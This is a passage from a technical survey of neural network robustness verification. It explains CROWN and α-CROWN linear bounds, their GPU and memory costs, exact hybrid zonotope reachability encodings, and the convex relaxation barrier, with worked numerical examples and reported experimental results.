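Here each first-layer ReLU has a single coefficient that combines its effects through h1 and h2. Interval arithmetic would have bounded those two effects separately. ReLU(g1) now has a negative coefficient and takes its upper line, 7(g1 + 5)/12. ReLU(g2) has a positive one and takes its lower line, for which Marzari and colleagues use slope 0:

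f ≥ −0.875g1 − 35.875 = −1.75x1 − 0.875x2 − 35.875

The minimum is at x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, where the bound is −42. The same procedure gives an upper bound of 24.3. The exact range, computed with a mixed-integer program, is about [−33, 18.9].

### Choosing the lower slope

The upper line has no free parameter because it is the lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU between l and u. The lower slope α can be chosen, and Zhang and colleagues proposed an adaptive rule that sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise.

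The aim is to minimize the area between the line αx and the ReLU. This area consists of a triangle of area (1 − α)u²/2 to the right of zero and another of area αl²/2 to the left. The total is linear in α, so there is always a minimum at α = 0 or α = 1. For a neuron with bounds [−1, 3], slope 1 leaves an area of 0.5 and slope 0 leaves 4.5.

Zhang and colleagues compared the adaptive rule with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). They measured the certified radius, the largest perturbation for which the bounds prove that the label cannot change to a chosen wrong one. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the adaptive rule raised the average radius for independent changes to each pixel by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169. It also increased computing time from 9.0 to 16.7 seconds on one CPU thread, probably in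 part because the lines are no longer parallel. Parallel lines give the upper and lower functions the same coefficients, so one substitution serves both.

However, minimizing the area at each neuron does not always give the tightest final bound. In the example network, l = −2 and u = 2, so every slope leaves the same area, but slope 0 gives v ≥ −2.5 and slope 1 gives v ≥ −4.5. Published rules break this tie differently. Zhang and colleagues' rule picks slope 1. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) states the condition as u > |l|, which picks slope 0.

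The adaptive rule also gives a poor bound in the deeper network, where there is no tie. It sets the slope to 1 for g2, whose bounds are [−10, 18], and the lower bound on f drops from −42 to −66, which is worse than the −56 from interval arithmetic. Slope 0 avoids this risk because, as Xu and colleagues note, it makes the relaxation provably tighter than interval arithmetic's. A tool can also compute both sets of bounds and keep the tighter limit on each side, since both are sound.

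### Tuning the slopes with α-CROWN

Every slope from 0 to 1 is sound, so a tool can search for the slopes that give the tightest bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this by gradient steps, a method now known as α-CROWN. The tool computes a bound with some starting slopes, then differentiates the bound with respect to every slope. It moves the slopes a little in the direction that increases a lower bound or decreases an upper bound, resets any slope that has left the interval from 0 to 1 to the nearer end, and repeats. It can stop after any step and still have a sound bound.

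In the deeper network, the lower bound on f depends on only one lower slope, the slope α for g2. At α = 0, the bound is −42 and its derivative with respect to α is 16.5. A gradient step of size 0.002 moves α to 0.033 and raises the bound to about −41.46. The best slope is about 0.08, where x2 drops out of the linear function and the bound reaches −40.69. The adaptive rule cannot find this value because it sets each lower slope to either 0 or 1.

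How much tuning the slopes can tighten the bound depends on whether the earlier layers' bounds stay fixed. If they do, the lines have fixed endpoints, and the best slopes give the same bound as the LP relaxation built from the same l and u. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a 2019 result by Salman and colleagues, who showed that the slopes correspond to dual variables of the linear program. α-CROWN with fixed earlier bounds therefore can't beat the LP, and it may do worse if the gradient steps stop short of the best slopes. In the example network, it can't give a tighter bound than v ≤ 0.5, which is the LP's bound.

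The tool can also tune the slopes that produced the earlier bounds. Tighter bounds on a hidden neuron shrink its triangle, so less error passes to later layers. An LP solver can't adjust the bounds l and u during a solve, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear.

In the deeper network, using a slope of about 0.29 for g2 when bounding h1 lowers h1's upper bound from 28 to 24.5. Using this new bound and a slope of about 0.07 for g2 in the final calculation raises the lower bound on f to −36.75. The same ReLU can have different slopes in different calculations because each calculation is sound on its own.

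| Method | Lower bound on f |
| --- | --- |
| CROWN, adaptive slope | −66 |
| Interval arithmetic | −56 |
| CROWN, slope 0 | −42 |
| α-CROWN, earlier bounds fixed | −40.69 |
| α-CROWN, earlier bounds tuned too | −36.75 |
| Exact minimum | −33 |

The CROWN rows and the row with fixed earlier bounds use interval arithmetic to bound the hidden layers. An LP with those same hidden-layer bounds would give −40.69, so tuning the earlier bounds gives a tighter bound than the LP here.

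Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a run of 200 gradient steps. CROWN with its starting slopes was much looser than an LP built from the same hidden-layer bounds, but α-CROWN soon became tighter than that LP as it improved those bounds. A new LP built from the improved bounds was slightly tighter than α-CROWN again. α-CROWN therefore beat the original LP because it had better hidden-layer bounds, which an LP can also use. Its main advantage is speed, since its bounding step can be one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving an LP.

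According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition-winning tool α,β-CROWN tunes the hidden-layer and final bounds together in this way. The β refers to an extension that handles the case splits in branch and bound.

### Why CROWN suits a GPU

CROWN suits GPUs, which are fastest when they perform the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers. All the neurons in a layer can be targets at once. Their coefficients form a matrix with one row per target, and step 3 multiplies that matrix by a layer's weight matrix. CROWN chooses a line for each entry by its sign. It uses no search or solver, so the amount of work for each layer can be calculated in advance.

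In a network with m layers of n neurons each, moving the coefficients for n targets back through one layer means multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications. The targets in layer k need k − 1 such products, so all the layers together need m(m − 1)/2. Counting upper and lower bounds separately, the total is m(m − 1)n³ multiplications, which Zhang and colleagues state as O(m²n³). Doubling the depth roughly quadruples the work, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight.

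For seven layers of 1,024 neurons, computing CROWN bounds takes about 45 billion multiplications, while interval arithmetic takes about 15 million. A GPU that does 10 trillion multiplications a second would finish the CROWN computation in about 5 milliseconds. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues certified a radius for a CIFAR-10 network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core.

The tool can also handle many input sets in one batch, such as different test images or different pieces of one input box. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN processes tens of thousands of pieces simultaneously. α-CROWN also works in batches, but it must repeat the bound calculation and compute gradients at every gradient step.

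### Where memory runs out

The coefficient matrix has one row for each target and one column for each neuron in the layer that the substitution has reached. On wide layers, this matrix can exhaust a GPU's memory before computing time becomes a problem.

The CIFAR-10 classifier from the previous section has 32,768 neurons in its first layer and 16,384 in its third. If a tool bounds the whole third layer at once and stores every coefficient, the matrix for the first layer has about 537 million entries. At four bytes each, that is 2.1 GB, or 4.3 GB for the upper and lower bounds together. A batch of eight images would need 34 GB for these matrices alone, more than the 24 GB on the largest GPU available to teams in the 2026 competition.

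The targets in a layer don't depend on one another, so a tool can process them in smaller groups, which saves memory but takes longer. In a convolutional network, many coefficients are zero because each neuron depends on only part of the image, and a tool can save memory by not storing these zeros. α-CROWN needs more memory than plain CROWN because computing the gradients normally requires keeping intermediate results from the whole substitution.

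Xu, Shi and colleagues ran into the memory limit when they trained networks to have tight bounds on four GTX 1080 Ti GPUs. They first applied the backward substitution only to the outputs, with one target per label. For one CIFAR-10 network, with ten labels, memory use rose from 4.7 GB in ordinary training to 43.7 GB. On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 labels, all four of their networks ran out of memory. They then made the training loss the only target, which reduced memory use to between 2.3 and 4.2 times that of ordinary training, and every network fitted in memory.

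### The auto_LiRPA library and cheaper variants

Early implementations of CROWN and similar methods worked only for particular network designs, so researchers had to derive the substitutions again for each new one. The auto_LiRPA library, which Xu and colleagues released with *Automatic Perturbation Analysis*, derives them automatically from a PyTorch model. LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, the family of methods that includes CROWN. α,β-CROWN uses auto_LiRPA to compute its bounds.

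The library treats a network as a graph of simple operations. Each type of operation has a rule for turning a linear bound in terms of its output into one in terms of its inputs, much as automatic differentiation has a rule for each operation's derivative. When several later operations use the same value, for example because of a shortcut that skips a layer, the library adds up the coefficients from all of them before it substitutes further back, so terms that arrive by different routes can cancel.

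The same framework covers several ways of computing bounds on the hidden layers, the step that accounts for most of CROWN's computation. One variant reduces this work by using interval arithmetic for the hidden layers and backward substitution only for the output, as in Marzari and colleagues' worked example. Another variant, forward mode, carries linear functions of the input from layer to layer, so the amount of computation depends on the number of inputs.

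| Method | Approximate cost, in ordinary runs of the network |
| --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic throughout | a small constant |
| Interval arithmetic, then backward substitution for the output | number of outputs |
| Forward mode | number of perturbed inputs |
| CROWN at every layer | number of neurons |

The MNIST classifiers with 4,804 ReLUs in the first section have 784 inputs and ten outputs. The work is therefore equivalent to roughly ten runs for the interval variant, 784 for forward mode and 4,800 for full CROWN. A GPU does many of these calculations in parallel, so the waiting times differ less.

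With a single hidden layer, as in the path to v in the example network, the interval variant gives the same bounds as full CROWN because interval arithmetic is exact for the first layer's pre-activations. Their bounds can differ starting at the third layer, where full CROWN uses second-layer bounds that account for some of the dependence between neurons.

Linear bounds can verify far more answers than interval arithmetic on networks not trained for verification. Xu and colleagues tested a Transformer that classified the sentiment of sentences with 82.0% accuracy, and measured how often they could prove its answer correct if one word might be replaced by a synonym. Interval arithmetic gave a verified accuracy of 0.6%, forward mode 60.6%, and forward mode followed by backward substitution for the output 65.0%. On an LSTM, an older type of language network, none of the three methods verified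 more than 0.6%.

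## What stays exact when CROWN bounds replace exact hulls

Replacing exact hulls with CROWN bounds does not change the computed reachable set, as long as the tool encodes every unstable ReLU exactly. The encoding does become larger and its LP relaxation weaker. If the tool also approximates something else, for example by relaxing some ReLUs to triangles, the choice of bounds can change the computed set.

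### Why any sound box gives the same set

Let S be the set of pre-activation vectors that a layer can produce, and let B be any box that contains S. The graph of the ReLU over S pairs each vector with its output:

G(S) = { (z, ReLU(z)) : z ∈ S }

Here ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. S may have a complicated shape, which makes G(S) hard to write down directly. G(B) is easy, because the coordinates of a box vary independently and each neuron has its own small graph. A tool therefore builds G(B) and then keeps only the pairs whose first part lies in S. This gives G(S) exactly:

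{ (z, a) ∈ G(B) : z ∈ S } = G(B ∩ S) = G(S)

The first equality holds because every pair in G(B) has the form (z, ReLU(z)) with z in B. The second holds because B contains S, so B ∩ S = S. ∎

The proof does not depend on how much larger B is than S, so the interval hull, CROWN bounds and a box a hundred times too wide all give the same graph.

The result extends to the whole network by induction. The encoding starts with the exact input set. If it describes one layer's outputs exactly, it also gives the next set S exactly, because the weighted sum is linear. Restricting the ReLU graph to S then gives exactly the next layer's outputs.

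In the example network, the exact hull of v is [−2.5, −0.5], while CROWN gives [−2.5, 0.5]. Over CROWN's interval, the graph of the last ReLU is flat from −2.5 to 0 and rises from 0 to 0.5. But the exact encoding of the first layer keeps v at or below −0.5, so v never enters the rising part and y is still 0.

The bounds must be sound. If B misses part of S, the same calculation gives G(B ∩ S), which omits some of the network's real behavior. For example, a false bound of z1 ≤ 1 would remove the input (1, 1), where z1 = 2. A programming or rounding error could produce such a bound.

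### What the published results establish

In their 2026 paper on recurrent networks, Zhang and Xu state the lemma behind their encoding only for the interval hull, but their algorithm uses CROWN bounds instead. They correctly remark that this preserves exactness, although the lemma as worded does not cover this case. The proof in Zhang and colleagues' 2023 paper on backward reachability does cover it, because it assumes only that the interval encloses the set.

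In their 2025 paper on convolutional networks, Zhang and Xu claim only that CROWN does not substantially affect accuracy. But they also state a theorem that the result is exact when two approximation parameters are zero, even though the algorithm uses CROWN throughout. The weaker claim fits the general case, in which those parameters are positive and the CROWN bounds can change the result.

The same is true of the big-M encoding, as Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues note in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023).

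Neither paper by Zhang and Xu compares a run using exact hulls with one using CROWN bounds. The proof establishes what would happen to the set with exact hulls, but only an experiment could show how many more neurons are classified as unstable with CROWN bounds, or how much time CROWN saves overall.

Some older experiments come close to this comparison. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used exact hulls on the ground robot described earlier and got the same reachable sets as with their 2023 method, which uses one wide range for every neuron. The 2023 paper also reports a pendulum test with a network of 12 ReLUs, each given the range [−100, 100]. The reachable sets matched those from RPM, a separate exact method, and the 2023 method computed 50 steps in 0.891 seconds, compared with 69.844 seconds for RPM.

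### The cost of extra unstable neurons

Looser bounds can make the encoding larger, because each additional unstable neuron needs its own two-piece graph. For a neuron with bounds l < 0 < u, one way to write this graph as a hybrid zonotope is:

a = u(1 + ξ1)/2

z = a + l(1 + ξ2)/2

ξ1 + ξ3 − β = −1

ξ2 + ξ4 + β = −1

Each ξ lies between −1 and 1, and β is −1 or 1. If β = 1, the last equation forces ξ2 and ξ4 to be −1. Then z = a, and both range from 0 to u. If β = −1, the third equation forces ξ1 and ξ3 to be −1, so a = 0 and z ranges from l to 0.

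One more equation sets z equal to the weighted sum from the previous layer. An unstable neuron therefore adds four continuous generators, one binary generator and three equations. A stable neuron adds none, because the tool can substitute a = z or a = 0 directly. If the input set has ng continuous generators, nb binary generators and nc equations, and the network has N unstable neurons, the encoding has:

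ng + 4N continuous generators, nb + N binary generators, nc + 3N equations

These are the size formulas in Zhang and Xu's 2026 paper. The encoding by Ortiz and colleagues has the same size per neuron, while the 2023 encoding by Zhang and colleagues needs six continuous generators and five equations per neuron. In both of these encodings, a stable neuron adds as much to the size as an unstable one.

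In the example, the input square has two continuous generators and no equations. With exact hulls, two neurons are unstable, so the encoding has 10 continuous generators, 2 binary generators and 6 equations. With CROWN bounds, the last ReLU also counts as unstable, so the encoding has 14 continuous generators, 3 binary generators and 9 equations.

The third binary generator doubles the number of sign combinations from four to eight. The four new combinations all require v ≥ 0, which no input satisfies, so they are empty and add nothing to the union. Empty combinations are common even without loose bounds. Ortiz and colleagues encoded a network with 40 ReLUs and found that only 829 of the 2^40 combinations (about a trillion) were possible. In the pendulum test, the five-step set had 60 binary generators but only 31 possible combinations. Because the empty combinations aren't known in advance,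 a solver may spend time ruling them out.

The LP relaxation also gets weaker. If β may take any value between −1 and 1, the equations above describe the triangle relaxation, and wider bounds give a larger triangle. When a solver maximizes y in the example, the exact hull proves that the last ReLU is always off, so the relaxation gives y ≤ 0. With CROWN bounds, the relaxation gives only y ≤ 0.5. The solver will still reach the true maximum of 0, but only after splitting the problem into cases.

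### Relaxing ReLUs under a binary limit

A tool can keep the encoding manageable by limiting the number of binary generators. Zhang and Xu (2026) score each unstable ReLU by the area of its triangle relaxation, −lu/2. They rank the ReLUs from all layers and time steps together, encode the highest-scoring ones exactly, up to the limit, and relax the rest to triangles.

The resulting set contains the exact reachable set. Raising the limit can shrink it but never enlarge it, and the set becomes exact when the limit covers every unstable ReLU. With N unstable ReLUs and a limit of b ≤ N, the ReLUs add b binary generators, 5N − b continuous generators and 3N equations. Relaxing a ReLU therefore makes its binary generator continuous and leaves the number of equations unchanged.

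Once the tool relaxes a ReLU, the bounds on later layers can affect the answer. The encoding then allows a set T of pre-activation vectors that may be larger than the true set S. Building the graph over a box B and restricting it to T gives G(B ∩ T). A tighter box removes more of the vectors that the network can't produce. An exact encoding has no such vectors to remove, so the choice of box makes no difference.

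### Binary limits on the example network

With CROWN bounds, the triangle areas in the example are 2 for each first-layer ReLU and 0.625 for the last one. The first-layer ReLUs therefore get the first two binary generators.

| Binary limit | ReLUs encoded exactly | Upper bound on y with CROWN bounds | Upper bound on y with the exact hull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | One in the first layer | 0.5 | 0 |
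| 2 | Both in the first layer | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | All three | 0 | 0 |

The upper line of the last ReLU is (v + 2.5)/6, which equals (a1 + a2)/6. As long as the tool relaxes this ReLU, the upper bound on y is one sixth of the largest value the encoding allows for a1 + a2.

At a limit of 0, the triangle relaxations of the two first-layer ReLUs allow a1 + a2 = 3, which gives y ≤ 0.5. If only the first ReLU is encoded exactly, the sum can still reach 3. At the input (1, 1), z1 = 2 gives a1 = 2, and the second ReLU's triangle allows a2 = 1 even though z2 = 0. Encoding both ReLUs exactly reduces the maximum of a1 + a2 to its true value of 2, so y ≤ 1/3.

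At this point the encoding allows only v ≤ −0.5, but the last ReLU's triangle still extends to v = 0.5 and allows positive outputs where the true output is 0. Only the third binary generator removes these positive outputs. The property y ≤ 0.1 is true, but with CROWN bounds the tool needs all three generators to prove it.

The area score picks the best pair in this case, so a different ranking would not help. If the tool instead encoded the last ReLU and one first-layer ReLU exactly, the encoding would still allow v = 0.5 and therefore y = 0.5.

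With the exact hull, the upper bound on v is −0.5, so the last ReLU is always off and the property holds at every limit, including 0. However, the tool has already solved a mixed-integer program with two binary variables to get that bound, so it does the exact calculation when computing the bounds instead of in the final encoding.

Ranking neurons by area won't always give a good selection, because the area measures how much error a triangle permits at one neuron, and that error may have little effect on the output. Loose bounds can also distort the ranking. A neuron that is actually stable can have a large triangle under CROWN bounds and be assigned a binary generator that would be more useful at another neuron. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that tighter bounds may improve the scores and give a smaller reachable set, although the result is sound either way.

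### The mass-spring-damper experiment

Zhang and Xu tested the binary limit on a model of two carts with springs and dampers. The four state variables are the position and velocity of each cart. They used recurrent networks, which carry hidden values from one time step to the next. One with 4 hidden neurons approximated the carts' motion, and another with 8 approximated the controller.

They computed the states the carts could reach at steps 2 to 5 from a box of starting states. There were 3, 5, 6 and 9 unstable ReLUs at these steps, respectively. Reaching step 5 takes four passes through the 12 hidden neurons, so only 9 of 48 ReLUs were unstable.

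A limit of 9 gave the exact sets, and a limit of 2 gave larger sets that contained them. By the size formulas, the ReLUs add the following to the encoding at step 5:

| Limit | Continuous generators | Binary generators | Equations | Sign combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 36 | 9 | 27 | 512 |
| 2 | 43 | 2 | 27 | 4 |

The paper plots the sets but gives neither computing times nor a measure of how much larger the relaxed sets are. With only nine unstable ReLUs, the exact encoding is so small that it hardly needs relaxing. The experiment shows that the limit works as intended, but it is too small to show how well the area score works for choosing among thousands of neurons.

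Exactness matters more in the second part of the experiment, where Zhang and Xu chose an unsafe region and worked backward to find every starting state that reaches it at step 5. Every state in an exact backward set leads to a real failure, whereas a relaxed set could also include states from which the carts stay safe.

### Removing neurons

The 2025 paper reduces the encoding in a different way, by removing neurons and replacing their outputs with intervals. Suppose neuron j has pre-activation bounds lj and uj, and wij is the weight from it to neuron i in the next layer. If R is the set of neurons the tool removes, it adds this interval to the bias of neuron i:

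ei = Σj∈R wij [ReLU(lj), ReLU(uj)]

The interval covers every contribution the removed neurons could make, so the result is sound. To decide which neurons to remove, Zhang and Xu compute a score for each:

hj = (ReLU(uj) − ReLU(lj)) Σi |wij|

The quantity hj is the total width that removing neuron j adds across the next layer. The tool removes neuron j if hj is at most a threshold ρ, so the total width of the new intervals is at most ρ times the number of neurons removed.

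The reduction loses exactness because the interval does not capture how the removed neuron depends on the input. In the example, removing the second neuron replaces a2 with [0, 2], so v = a1 + [0, 2] − 2.5. Since a1 can reach 2, v and y can now reach 1.5. This upper bound is as loose as the one from interval arithmetic, even though the first-layer bounds are exact and the tool still encodes a1 exactly.

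When CROWN bounds replace exact hulls, each removed neuron adds a wider interval, but the tool may remove fewer neurons because their scores are higher. The final set could therefore be larger or smaller than with exact hulls. For example, let ρ = 0.1 and take a neuron whose exact output range is [0, 0.08] and whose outgoing weights have absolute values that sum to 1. With the exact hull, the tool removes the neuron and adds an error of width 0.08. If CROWN gives [0, 0.09], the tool still removes the neuron but adds an error of width 0.09. If CROWN gives [0, 0.12], the tool keeps the neuron and adds no error.

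On the CIFAR-10 classifier with 62,464 neurons, the method kept 3,295 neurons at a perturbation radius of 0.001 and 3,812 at 0.01. Zhang and Xu describe this as a 90% reduction in each layer, which is roughly right for most layers, but the method kept 269 of the last layer's 512 neurons at the larger radius. They report no verification rate for this network, so the effect of the reduction on accuracy is unknown.

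The method can also use a parameter γ between 0 and 1, instead of a binary limit, to choose which ReLUs to relax to triangles. It relaxes an unstable ReLU if the smaller of |l|/u and u/|l| is at most γ. This ratio is small when zero lies close to one end of the interval [l, u]. Setting γ = 0 keeps every ReLU exact, and γ = 1 relaxes all the unstable ones. With CROWN bounds in the example, the smaller ratio is 1 for each first-layer ReLU and 0.2 for the last. A γ below 0.2 therefore gives y ≤ 0, while a γ of at least 0.2 but less than 1 relaxes only the last ReLU and gives y ≤ 1/3.

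### Verifying MNIST classifiers

Zhang and Xu compared this method with α-CROWN on two convolutional MNIST classifiers, using 1,000 images for each setting. The test lets every pixel with a value of at least d, out of a maximum of 255, vary between 0 and 255δ. Lowering d lets more pixels vary, and raising δ widens their range.

| Network | d | δ | Verified, hybrid zonotope | Verified, α-CROWN | Seconds, hybrid zonotope | Seconds, α-CROWN |
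| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 245 | 0.01 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 0.514 | 0.259 |
| Small | 230 | 0.015 | 80.9% | 80.9% | 0.706 | 0.343 |
| Small | 200 | 0.05 | 69.2% | 67.9% | 1.751 | 0.592 |
| Large | 245 | 0.01 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 0.809 | 0.319 |
| Large | 230 | 0.015 | 80.5% | 80.4% | 1.420 | 0.412 |
| Large | 200 | 0.05 | 68.8% | 66.7% | 3.604 | 0.655 |

The hybrid zonotope method took two to more than five times as long, and it verified noticeably more images only in the hardest setting, where it verified 13 more on the small network and 21 on the large one. Dividing the extra computing time for all 1,000 images by these gains gives about 89 and 140 seconds per additional image.

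Zhang and Xu attribute the gain to the shape of the reachable set. α-CROWN represents the outputs as a box, while a hybrid zonotope can keep the relationships between them. Suppose one label's score s ranges from 0 to 3 and a rival's score is always s − 1. The first score is always higher, even though the intervals [0, 3] and [−1, 2] overlap. A verifier can prove this from a set that keeps the relationship but not from the box.

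This experiment compares bounds used as part of an encoding with bounds used as the final answer, not CROWN bounds with exact hulls. The paper doesn't give the values of ρ and γ for these runs, so it is unclear how close the reachable sets were to exact.

### When the bounds are the answer

If a tool reports CROWN's output bounds directly, any looseness in them remains in the result because no exact encoding follows to correct it. This is why CROWN alone failed to prove y ≤ 0.1 in the example.

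Loose hidden-layer bounds also loosen the output bounds. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, giving α-CROWN tighter neuron bounds from another method reduced the width of its output intervals by about 33%. In an exact encoding, the same change would not have affected the reachable set.

In control, the error can grow over time because each step starts from an approximation of the previous one. On the ground robot, Zhang and colleagues found that the sets from two other tools, NNV and ReachLP, tended to become more conservative at later steps, while their own sets did not, even when they approximated the controller.

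In an example from the 2023 paper, using an exact encoding mattered far more than having tight bounds. Zhang and colleagues checked whether a double integrator with a small neural controller could enter an unsafe region within five steps. Two methods based on convex relaxations falsely reported a danger because the rectangles they produced were too large. The exact encoding proved the system safe in under 0.6 seconds, even with bounds of [−400, 400] for every ReLU.

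### When the input set is not a box

In control, the input set is often the previous step's reachable set, which may be too complicated for CROWN to handle quickly. A tool can enclose this set in a box and run CROWN on the box. The bounds are sound for the original set because the box contains it.

The result stays exact if the tool uses the box only to compute the bounds and keeps the original set in the encoding. If the inputs of the example network must satisfy x1 = x2, then z2 and a2 are always 0. The smallest box around these inputs is the whole square, where CROWN bounds z2 by [−2, 2]. The tool therefore treats the second ReLU as unstable, but the encoding still contains x1 = x2, so a2 can only be 0. If the tool replaced the input set with the square, a2 could reach 2.

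For the same reason, bounds that hold over a large region also hold over every part of it, so a tool can encode the network once and reuse the encoding for any input set inside that region. Zhang and Xu do this by building a set of pairs that link each starting state to the state it leads to, then keeping only the pairs that start in the region of interest. But more ReLUs are unstable over a large region than over a small one, so for forward reachability Zhang and Xu recommend computing the bounds and the encoding from the actual starting set.

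## How loose CROWN bounds are, and why

If every ReLU before a neuron is stable, the neuron is a linear function of the input and CROWN's bounds on it are exact. All the looseness therefore comes from unstable ReLUs. CROWN bounds each one above and below with straight lines, chooses the lines for each neuron separately, and fits them to earlier bounds on the ReLU's input that may already be too wide.

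### Tracing the error

The error in a CROWN bound has an exact formula. Suppose CROWN bounds a pre-activation f(x) from above by the linear function U(x). Let Λj be the coefficient of ReLU j when the substitution reaches it, and let ej(x) be the vertical distance, at input x, between that ReLU and the line that replaces it. Replacing ReLU j raises the expression by |Λj|ej(x), and all the other steps are exact, so:

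U(x) − f(x) = Σj |Λj| ej(x)

Stable neurons add nothing to this sum. For an unstable neuron, the upper line meets the ReLU at l and u and is furthest above it at 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l).

In the example network, both coefficients are 1 and both first-layer neurons have bounds [−2, 2]. At the input (1, 1), z1 = 2 and z2 = 0. The upper line for the first neuron is exact there, but the upper line for the second is 1 too high, so CROWN's upper bound on a1 + a2 at this input is 3, while the true value is 2.

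With only one of these ReLUs, CROWN's upper bound would be exact, because its upper line meets the ReLU at the neuron's maximum input. With both, the bound is loose because z1 and z2 can't both be 2. Every pair the network can produce satisfies |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, but CROWN chooses each line from one neuron's interval alone.

The first-layer bounds in the example are exact, so wide early bounds play no part in this error. They matter more in the deeper network from the section on CROWN, where the true minimum of f is −33. The best lower bound that triangle relaxations can give there depends heavily on the upper bound for the hidden neuron h1:

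| Source of the bound on h1 | Upper bound on h1 | Lower bound on f |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | 28 | −40.69 |
| LP, or α-CROWN with tuned slopes | 24.5 | −36.75 |
| Exact hull | 22 | −33.65 |

Exact hidden bounds would remove about 7 of the 7.7 units of error. The last 0.65 comes from the triangles themselves.

### Input radius, unstable neurons and depth

A larger input radius makes more neurons unstable and also increases the error at each one. Suppose a pre-activation equals c at the center of the input set and can move by sε in either direction when the radius is ε. The neuron becomes unstable once sε exceeds |c|, and the largest error of its upper line is then:

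(s²ε² − c²)/(2sε)

With c = 1 and s = 10, the error is zero up to a radius of 0.1. Doubling the radius from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the error by 2.5, from 0.75 to 1.875.

Each neuron that becomes unstable adds a term to the sum, so bounds tend to get looser as the share of unstable neurons rises. That share is only a rough guide because the error varies between neurons. The upper line is off by at most 0.01 for a neuron with bounds [−0.01, 4], but by as much as 1 for a neuron with bounds [−2, 2].

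Depth adds terms and widens the bounds that later lines depend on. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, shows how quickly bounds can widen with interval arithmetic. The width of a neuron's interval is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 3 and the ReLUs cut nothing off, the intervals triple in width at every layer and are 243 times as wide after five layers. CROWN's bounds usually widen more slowly because terms can cancel.

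*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) measured how loose the bounds were on small regression networks with one input. CROWN's output interval was on average 13% wider than the range found by sampling for four-layer networks and 26% wider for eight-layer ones. α-CROWN's was only 0.2% wider at both depths, so nearly all of CROWN's excess width on these networks came from its choice of slopes.

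### The convex relaxation barrier

Choosing better slopes isn't enough on harder networks because, with fixed earlier bounds, even the best slopes can only match the LP built from triangle relaxations. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the same limit holds for a large family of methods that relax each ReLU separately, including several that work with dual problems. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

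By tuning the earlier bounds, α-CROWN can get a tighter result than an LP built from looser ones, but not a tighter result than a procedure that also uses LPs to compute every hidden bound, layer by layer. Both methods start from the same first-layer bounds. At each later layer, the LP bounds are at least as tight, so the LP's triangles at the next layer are at least as small. In the deeper network above, both methods give −36.75.

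Salman and colleagues ran this all-LP procedure to measure how much verifiers lost by using faster methods. They compared it with a fast method by Wong and Kolter, closely related to CROWN, and with the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, whose solver had a one-hour time limit. The experiments used a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 CPU-years.

One test measured robust error, the share of test images that the network gets wrong under some allowed perturbation. These are the results for MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

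| Training | Radius | Robust error, from MILP | Upper bound, all LPs | Upper bound, fast method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For verification | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
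| For verification | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

The MILP column gives a range when the solver ran out of time on some images. For the ordinary network at a radius of 0.02, solving all the LPs lowered the upper bound from 35.11% to 26.41%, but the true figure is at most 13.48%. Most of the gap between the original bound and the true figure therefore came from the relaxation itself, and a better solver for the same relaxation would not have removed that part.

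A second test measured the largest radius each method could certify, using ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or attack-based training, even the all-LP radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radius at which an attack succeeded.

### Getting past the barrier

The barrier applies to methods that relax each ReLU using only the interval of its pre-activation. A method can get past it by using more information, such as the inputs that make up the pre-activation.

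In the example network, a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) equals either 0 or x1 + x2. Both are at most 1 + x2 inside the input square, so a1 is too. Similarly, a2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two inequalities gives a1 + a2 ≤ 2, so v ≤ −0.5. This bound is exact and proves the property without any binary variables. The triangle relaxation gives only the weaker bound a1 ≤ 1 + (x1 + x2)/2.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* derives every inequality of this kind for a neuron a = ReLU(w·x + b) whose inputs lie in a box. For each input i, let pi be the end of its interval that makes wixi smallest and qi the other end. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at p and the rest are at q. Take any I for which ℓ(I) is at least 0 but would become negative if one more input h joined the set. Then:

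a ≤ Σi∈I wi(xi − pi) + ℓ(I)(xh − ph)/(qh − ph)

Setting I = {2} and h = 1 for the first neuron in the example gives ℓ(I) = 0 and a1 ≤ x2 + 1. The inequalities of this form, together with a ≥ 0, a ≥ w·x + b and the input bounds, describe the convex hull of the neuron's graph, which is the smallest convex set containing it.

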